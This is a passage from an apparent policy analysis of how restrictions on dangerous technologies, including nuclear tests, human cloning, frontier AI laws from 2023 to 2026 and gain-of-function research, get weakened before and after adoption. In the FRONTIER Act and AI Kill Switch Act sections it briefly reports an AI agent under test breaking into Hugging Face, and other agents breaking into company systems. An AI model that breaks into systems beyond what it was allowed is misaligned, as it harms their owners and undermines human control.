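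Some of the decline might have happened without a treaty. The pause in testing that began in 1958 also reduced fallout. The amount of strontium-90 falling on the northern hemisphere dropped by three-quarters between 1959 and 1960, then rose tenfold by 1963 after testing resumed. The Soviet record is the best evidence that the treaty itself mattered. Up to 1963 the Soviet Union had carried out 219 of its 221 tests in the atmosphere, so its generals clearly did not prefer to test underground, but after signing it carried out no more atmospheric tests.

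The treaty was therefore weaker than what campaigners had asked for, though probably more than most people expected in 1962, after years of failed talks and a record number of tests. Whether it achieved its goal depends on which danger the ban was meant to address. It removed nearly all of the fallout, but weapons designers went on developing new warheads underground.

### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

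In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies. According to The Washington Times (2003), governments agreed "almost universally" on this aim but disagreed about cloning human embryos for medical research. The United States and Costa Rica wanted to ban both. Belgium led a rival draft that would have banned only the cloning of babies and let each country decide about research cloning.

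By the autumn of 2003 the total ban had 45 sponsors and the Belgian draft had 14, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. On 6 November Iran moved, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, to put the question off for two years. The Assembly's legal committee approved the delay by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Belgium, Britain and China voted for it, and the United States voted against. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year. Britain then said it would never join a treaty meant to ban research cloning worldwide, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*.

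In November 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by agreeing to negotiate a declaration instead of a treaty. It passed a text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and with protecting human life. South Africa thought the wording deliberately ambiguous. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the British representative called the declaration "a weak, non-binding political statement" that would not affect his country's support for stem cell research.

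The final text was wider in scope than the original proposal but much weaker in force. The countries that had first proposed the treaty split over the text, with Germany voting for it and France against. The treaty lost its binding force largely because of pressure from governments that wanted a stricter ban. They had enough votes to insist on a total ban but could not make Britain, China or Japan join one, while a narrower treaty might have bound nearly every country. The United States was asking for a ban stricter than its own law, since the Senate had not passed a cloning ban.

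Even without a treaty, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to the Raelian religious movement announced the birth of one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

National bans are part of the reason. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, and Canada and Norway told the Assembly in 2005 that their laws already forbade cloning babies. These laws probably keep respectable clinics and scientists away, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries have no such law. The United States has no federal ban, but it is not a clear example of a country without restrictions, because some states forbid cloning babies and the Food and Drug Administration has said since the late 1990s that anyone who tried it would need its permission.

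The biology is a stronger deterrent. The Scottish scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Using cells from a fetus, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Using cells from adult monkeys, they placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogates, and the two babies born soon died. Trying this with women would mean many miscarriages and probably some dead infants. Few people want a cloned child enough to take that risk when infertile couples have better options.

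Low demand and poor odds have probably mattered more than the law, although nobody can separate their effects precisely. The treaty's failure therefore did little harm. It also shows little about what would happen if governments failed to restrict a technology that worked well and many people wanted.

### Does a diluted rule fail?

One reason for doubt is that many first drafts are opening bids. The Americans began the test ban talks by asking for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by 1963. Anyone who thought 20 were needed to catch cheating would have concluded that the Americans had given up most of their security, but they may never have expected to get 20. Similarly, in Groll and O'Halloran's model of lobbying in the previous section, an agency that expects lobbying proposes a stricter rule than it wants.

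A legislator who expects fierce resistance may instead ask for little from the start. Such a bill could pass unchanged and still be far too weak, as Utah's bill on safety plans would have been if the danger had called for a licence. The French and German proposal on cloning also seems to have been deliberately modest, since it covered only what nearly everyone already opposed. Comparing the first draft with the final text can therefore exaggerate how much opposition weakened a policy, or miss the weakening completely.

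A weak measure is sometimes enough. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing was only a set of parallel promises, but it stopped almost all tests for nearly three years, until one government no longer wanted it. The partial test ban treaty lasted because the military could do nearly all its work underground, where tests did not cause the harm that had frightened the public. A partial rule on AI would need a similar substitute, one that lets developers do most of their work without the danger. A cap on the largest training runs would not have one if developers could reach the same dangerous abilities with smaller runs.

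A weak law may also affect whether a stronger one follows. A 1979 essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, argues that laws creating regulators start as compromises with limited powers and budgets, which the agencies then tend to outgrow. American drug law developed roughly this way. The law of 1906 mainly punished false labels. Companies didn't have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people the year before. The Montreal Protocol also started weak, but its members tightened it much faster.

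The test ban is a less encouraging example. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* credits the 1963 treaty with setting up a framework for the comprehensive ban, and the treaty's preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all tests. But states did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the nuclear powers set off 1,446 more explosions in the meantime. A 1991 conference of the treaty's members failed to extend it to underground tests, because any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties and the United States and Britain were opposed.

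The treaty also seems to have reduced demand for a stronger one. In 1984, the historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, and he counted the treaty among the causes, along with others such as the Vietnam War. This is close to what Edelman's theory predicts, but the reassurance was real, because the treaty got rid of the fallout that people had feared in their children's milk. Once testing moved underground, people stopped noticing it, and pressure to stop the arms race weakened. The early drug law, by contrast, left people exposed to dangerous medicines, which could still cause a scandal.

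## AI laws from first draft to final text, 2023 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, the first major attempt by an American legislature to restrict frontier AI. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. They could not have started training a model, or released it, while there was an unreasonable risk that it would help cause mass deaths or comparable damage. The bill counts as a restriction because it forbade the release of unreasonably dangerous models, even though no official had to approve a model in advance.

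To win support, Wiener accepted amendments in August that weakened the bill. They dropped the new agency and the perjury penalty, and mostly limited the attorney general to suing after a model had done harm or was about to. By then the ban covered use and release but no longer training. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and Amodei wrote afterwards that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

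In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it might give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, is narrower, since it keeps the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Narrow coverage therefore can't have been his main worry, or at least it worried him much less once the law no longer forbade anything.

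Wiener's first version of SB 53, in January 2025, only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He added safety rules in July, after experts convened by Newsom had recommended more transparency, and before the final vote legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits. The final law is a much weaker version of SB 1047 but much stronger than the January draft. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

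SB 53 comes close to a restriction in one way, by requiring developers to follow the plans they publish. A company that promises not to release a certain kind of model breaks the law if it releases one anyway. But the company writes the plan and can change it if it publishes its reasons, and SB 53 sets no limits beyond those the company chooses.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that both chambers passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of SB 53. She signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the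 maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In both states, a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases passed every committee and both chambers, but the governor blocked it. Technology companies lobbied both governors. Immergut asks who controls the stage at which opponents can stop a law. In both cases it was the governor. The power to veto also let Hochul rewrite her state's bill after legislators had passed it, because they knew she could reject it.

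Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the first big federal draft appeared in June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The law requires outside audits, which California had dropped. This modest addition runs against the usual weakening of such laws, since two large states had just settled on weaker requirements. An auditor can report that a company is breaking its own safety plan, but the company still needs nobody's approval to release a model, so SB 315 is not a restriction either.

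Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued to stop the law.

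No court had ruled on the lawsuits when Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law mainly requires companies to tell people that they are using AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The 2024 act never took effect. The lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun, because the first postponement came months before the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

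Neither version required anyone to get permission. The first set a standard of care for using AI in certain decisions, which was stricter than a notice requirement but did not limit the building of dangerous models.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to make the developers of all such models assess and reduce the models' risks. That November, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected and called for developers to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies lobbied against the rules.

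France, Germany and Italy could credibly threaten to block the whole AI Act. In the Council, where the member states vote, four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a proposal. These three have nearly half the population, so they needed just one more country.

They got part of what they wanted. Under the compromise of December 2023, developers of all general-purpose models have fairly light duties, such as documenting how they trained them. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The compromise was weaker than Parliament's version but far stronger than the Commission's original draft.

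The Act also lets the Commission, from August 2026, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. No American law on frontier AI contains such a power. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before release, so the Commission has to notice the danger and act after the model is on the market. That is a weak safeguard against a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies, and against a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

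A code of practice added detail to the law's general duties. Independent experts published a first draft in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025. The first draft listed six systemic risks, while the final text requires developers to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research are no longer on the core list. Leaving out the automation of AI research looks worse now, because companies have since begun to hand large parts of their research to AI.

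Under the safety chapter of the code, developers are supposed to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and not go ahead if a model exceeds it. As with SB 53, the weakness is that developers set the level themselves. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Separate parts of the Act deal with how people use AI. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. European companies had spent more than a year asking for a delay, and the technical standards for complying were late. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties for uses such as screening job applicants to December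 2027 and those for AI built into products to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse.

The Omnibus weakened the high-risk rules mainly by delaying them, since legislators left the duties largely in place. Its new ban on apps that make child abuse images was easy to pass because hardly any company would defend one, whereas thousands of companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules.

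### Voluntary testing in Washington

By the time Trump signed his order on 2 June 2026, the idea of drug-style approval for new models had been reduced to an invitation for developers to show them to the government early. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this with a bill that would make such reviews compulsory. The order asks agencies to write a framework for the reviews, and the White House sent a draft to the leading developers for comment in July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) found that no draft was public by the end of that month. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering an independent regulator, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, with industry input.

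The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September followed the same approach. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Neither the order nor the accord meets the first requirement of a restriction, a binding rule.

In the meantime, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did this without a new AI law, using existing powers as the Centers for Disease Control did with evictions. The controls may be the toughest action any American government has taken against a frontier model, but they did not last long. The government lifted them around the start of July, ending what Lau and colleagues call a standoff with wide effects on AI politics. Export controls are also designed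 to keep technology from foreigners, which makes them poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt to write a federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

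Reactions split roughly as Olson and Wilson would expect. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to the preemption clause. Some House Democrats did too, saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

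The package was also too broad for Congress to handle easily. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills on subjects like research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

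The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. It is more elaborate than the June draft and stricter in several ways. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the Act's duties in tiers.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
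| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan; pass an outside audit every year |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also keep a licensed verifier with continuing access to its records |

The spending test covers companies that spend billions on training but haven't sold much yet, which the June draft would not have covered. However, audits became yearly instead of half-yearly.

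Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if the secretary makes a new finding. A developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. A verifier that thinks a model presents such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours.

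By the definition used here, the bill would permit a restriction without imposing one. A model could go on sale unless the secretary acted, and the main job of the secretary's department is to promote American business. The bill would also make this power the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Officials might therefore lose whatever authority they have under older laws, depending on how courts read that clause.

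The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a fairly loose standard for acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model that would bring benefits of $200 billion would pass even if it had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion, because the expected loss would be $100 billion. Many people would not accept those odds, and most safety rules for aircraft or reactors aim for far lower ones.

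The bill also allowed a new under secretary to raise the computing threshold by regulation but not to lower it. DeepSeek-R1 needed about a twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations, so if models of that size turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

It is harder to judge whether licensing verifiers would work. Developers choose and pay their own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. But the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. This rule may matter more than the size of the fines, though news reports about whether a bill is "strong" rarely mention such details.

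Critics and sponsors of the FRONTIER Act agreed that it fell short. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect". In a statement included in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he said Congress needed a bill "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law." He wanted a stricter law but backed a weaker bill because he thought it could win enough votes.

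After the elections changed the balance of votes, Trahan published on 19 November an outline of a stricter version of the July bill. It would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one, whereas the July bill's preemption clause was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to help build its next models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the bill's text.

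If federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require audits twice a year but apply the rule to fewer companies, and developers would go to court over cases like that. Supporters of strict rules would still prefer this to a federal law that overrides state laws altogether.

The rewrite is stricter but not obviously closer to becoming law. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, who will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Obernolte's name on the July bill was one reason to think Republicans might vote for it.

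### Bills with a stronger stop

Other members of Congress have proposed powers that go further. The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

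This is close to a licence, and so to a restriction in the strict sense. But MeriTalk reports that the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so an agency with too few staff would in effect approve models by failing to review them in time. Drafters could instead keep a model off the market until the review is finished, but developers would object much more strongly.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and it sets fines of up to $20 million a day. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would apparently not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others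 and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in started inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest measure in September. Their bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress set up an agency to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring. None of these bills had passed either chamber by the start of December.

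### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had written and been circulating among legislators. The draft had attracted attention partly because Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned about safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to be able to ground unsafe models as it does unsafe aircraft.

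Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act would license them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new law.

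The bigger difference is who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary issues an order and the model stays off the market while the developer contests it. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, which could stay on the market until the court agreed. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale. Judges often weigh harm on both sides in such decisions, so the omission might matter less than Calvin fears, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it in court.

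The draft would override state laws on frontier AI much as the FRONTIER Act would, and it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to block a frontier model. That reading seems right, although the power the draft would remove is mostly untested, since no state court has yet stopped a frontier model on such grounds.

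Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on security inside AI companies and its ways of dealing with models that escape containment or automate AI research. Anthropic also had reason to distrust officials who could stop a model on their own authority, because the government had just done this to one of its models. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against a president who uses safety powers to punish a company he dislikes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point less kindly, writing that Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

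After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. For now, the court procedure is unchanged. The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison, since the aviation regulator can ground a plane before arguing the case.

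The episode is evidence that Anthropic is a bootlegger, but a wish to protect itself from an unpredictable government would explain most of the same clauses. If a future draft had strong protections against political abuse and still no licensed evaluators, that would favor the bootlegger explanation, because licensing evaluators would expose Anthropic to a hostile president much less than an emergency order would.

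### How the drafts changed

State legislators found it easier to require AI companies to disclose information than to prohibit conduct. California, New York and Illinois all have disclosure laws, while governors kept the two bans on dangerous releases from becoming law. This pattern is real but comes from only three states. Congress has not passed a disclosure law for frontier AI either, so there is no federal evidence that disclosure rules are easier to pass than bans. European legislators enacted a power to withdraw models from the market in the same Act as the disclosure duties, despite opposition from three of the largest governments.

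AI disclosure laws have become stricter since 2025. California gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York gave them 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. Legislators seem to have started from another state's text and strengthened it. Krehbiel's model implied that a modest first law makes a stricter one harder to pass, but so far that has not happened with these laws. This would fit the model if legislators' preferences changed, and an obvious reason for such a change is that AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

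A less hopeful explanation is that the added rules have cost companies little. The leading developers already wrote safety plans before any law required them, and an auditor is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. If that is why companies have accepted tighter rules, the tightening should stop once a rule might keep a profitable model off the market. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act reached about that point, and governors vetoed the former and weakened the latter.

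The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the best evidence against this, because both Republicans and Democrats sponsored a bill that would let an official halt a model. But sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one. The evidence will be stronger if the emergency power is still in the bill after a committee vote and the final text still gives it to the secretary.

| Measure | Strictest form | What legislators or officials removed or added | Who pressed for the change | Position in December 2026 |
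|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ban on training or releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Removed the new agency, the perjury penalty and the ban on training | Developers, including Anthropic; then Newsom | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans with outside audits | Added safety rules to a whistleblower bill; removed audits | Newsom's experts for the safety rules | In force; disclosure only |
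| New York RAISE Act | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Removed the ban; cut the fines | Hochul and technology companies | Starts January 2027; disclosure only |
| Colorado AI Act | Duty of care against discrimination | Replaced by a duty to give notice | Polis, companies; xAI and the Justice Department in court | 2024 act never took effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure with outside audits | Added the audits California dropped | Illinois legislators | Law; no approval needed for release |
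| EU rules on general-purpose models | Parliament's 2023 duties for all such models | Kept the heavier duties for the largest; added a power to withdraw models | France, Germany and Italy for lighter rules | In force; no approval needed for release |
| EU high-risk duties | Start in August 2026 | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | European companies; late technical standards | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
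| June 2026 order | Drug-style approval, which officials only studied | Left voluntary access of up to 30 days | Trump's advisers and some technology executives | In force; voluntary |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and internal controls | No binding version | Trump opposed binding limits | Signed; unenforceable |
| FRONTIER Act | July's emergency orders, with November's protection for stricter state laws | Added a federal floor and audits of AI-driven research | Trahan, after the elections | Not passed; rewrite has no published text |
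| Anthropic's draft | Court orders to block a model | Company promises to revise the preemption clause | Safety advocates | Not introduced as a bill |

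## What happens to restrictions after they are adopted

Erosion is the weakening of a restriction after its adoption. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the law took effect, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but most AI laws are too new to show how well such rules last. Older restrictions are better evidence, and three of them changed in very different ways: US policy on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, US limits on selling AI chips to China, and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer.

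### How a rule weakens without a defeat

Repealing a restriction usually requires as many consents as adopting it did, so opponents often seek exemptions, a looser interpretation or a smaller enforcement budget instead. They can also block updates to the rule as the technology changes.

The United States first reinterpreted and then withdrew from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences using new technology such as lasers. The reinterpretation failed because Congress refused to pay for such tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the old reading in 1993. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Withdrawal was the more drastic step, but it succeeded because the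 president could take it without a vote in Congress.

Legislators can weaken a law without changing its wording by cutting the budget for enforcing it. Congress cut the budget of the Internal Revenue Service, which collects US federal taxes, for most of the 2010s. The agency audited about 0.9 per cent of individual tax returns for 2010 and about 0.25 per cent for 2019, so tax evaders faced a much smaller risk of being caught, although they still had to report the same income.

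The political scientist Jacob Hacker gave the name "drift" to changes in a policy's effects when the policy itself stays the same. In a 2004 article on American social programmes, he argued that opponents who could not repeal popular benefits could still block attempts to adapt them to new risks. *Beyond Continuity* (2005), by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, lists drift among several kinds of gradual change. Two others are conversion, in which officials turn an old rule to a new purpose, and layering, in which they add new rules beside the old one until the additions matter more. Adding exemptions to a rule year after year is a kind of layering.

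Drift requires the least agreement, because nobody has to do anything. A 1986 American law let the police read emails without a judge's warrant once the messages had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and Congress assumed that people who left messages on a server that long had abandoned them. Twenty-five years later, people kept most of their private correspondence online, so a law meant to protect privacy left much of that correspondence exposed. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate.

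An AI rule based on a fixed amount of computing power would weaken quickly. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. A developer would need about 10^25 operations after two years and about 10^24 after four. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the first such model and miss almost all the later ones. The developers' allies could keep the law weak without repealing it if they found 41 senators to block a lower threshold.

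### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after Congress passed them. He focused on reforms that served the general public at the expense of organised groups, the kind of reform that Olson's theory predicts will be vulnerable. He concluded that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, either by breaking up the old coalition or by leading people to make investments that they would lose if the reform ended.

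Airline deregulation was hard to reverse because it changed both the government and the industry. Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency that had controlled them at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new carriers entered the market, so even companies that had opposed the reform had little of the old system to return to. The 1996 farm law was easier to undo. It was supposed to end farmers' reliance on subsidies tied to crop prices, but farmers kept their organisations and their allies on the agriculture committees. When prices fell in 1998, Congress sent emergency aid, and in 2002 it brought price-linked subsidies back.

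Patashnik's cases mostly concern subsidies, taxes and markets, so they are only a rough guide to technology. But they suggest that simple bans are vulnerable, because the losers stay in business and still want to overturn the ban, and there may be nobody whose livelihood depends on keeping it. A licensing system creates inspectors and auditors who would lose work if it ended. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be such a group, although they would also depend on the developers who pay them.

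### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause stopped 21 projects, but over the next three years the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, exempted ten of them.

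The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Funding agencies had to refer proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create or use especially dangerous pathogens to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which weighed the risks and benefits. HHS lists only four projects that the panel reviewed, including two older ones that the pause had affected.

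There may have been only four reviews because some proposals never reached the panel. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the words "reasonably anticipated" left so much room for interpretation that the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. Officials at the NIH, who had already judged a project worth funding, decided whether the panel would see it. Scientists may also have proposed little dangerous work, perhaps because they expected trouble.

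The coronavirus research that the NIH helped to fund in Wuhan never went to the panel. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) counts this among the framework's failures, but NIH officials maintained that the work did not meet the definition. Outsiders could not easily check such judgements. In January 2026, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks or how many projects involved these pathogens.

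The Biden administration tried to close the gap in May 2024 with a policy that sent more experiments to special review, but it was narrower than a version floated the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) but regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects. The policy was due to start a year later. The second Trump administration put it under review before then, and the older rules still applied in the meantime, according to Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

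On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, which was due by 2 September. The NIH promised to end its support for such work in countries of concern and to suspend the rest. In July it said it was suspending 40 projects. Critics of this research were dismayed that the list included almost no virus projects and consisted mostly of work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

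The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Britschgi that the NIH officials in charge of virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. Ebright is a committed opponent of the research, and the order's definition was vague enough to allow honest disagreement. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts quoted in Science at the time thought it too broad. But a vague definition does not explain well why so many of the gaps involved viruses, the main reason for the order. The September deadline then passed without a policy. The NIH denied that it was resisting.

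The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars agencies from funding "dangerous" research, which includes work that is meant to make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment and that could seriously harm society. Agencies may fund "potential" cases if an outside review body first advises that the work is not dangerous under the policy's definition. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition.

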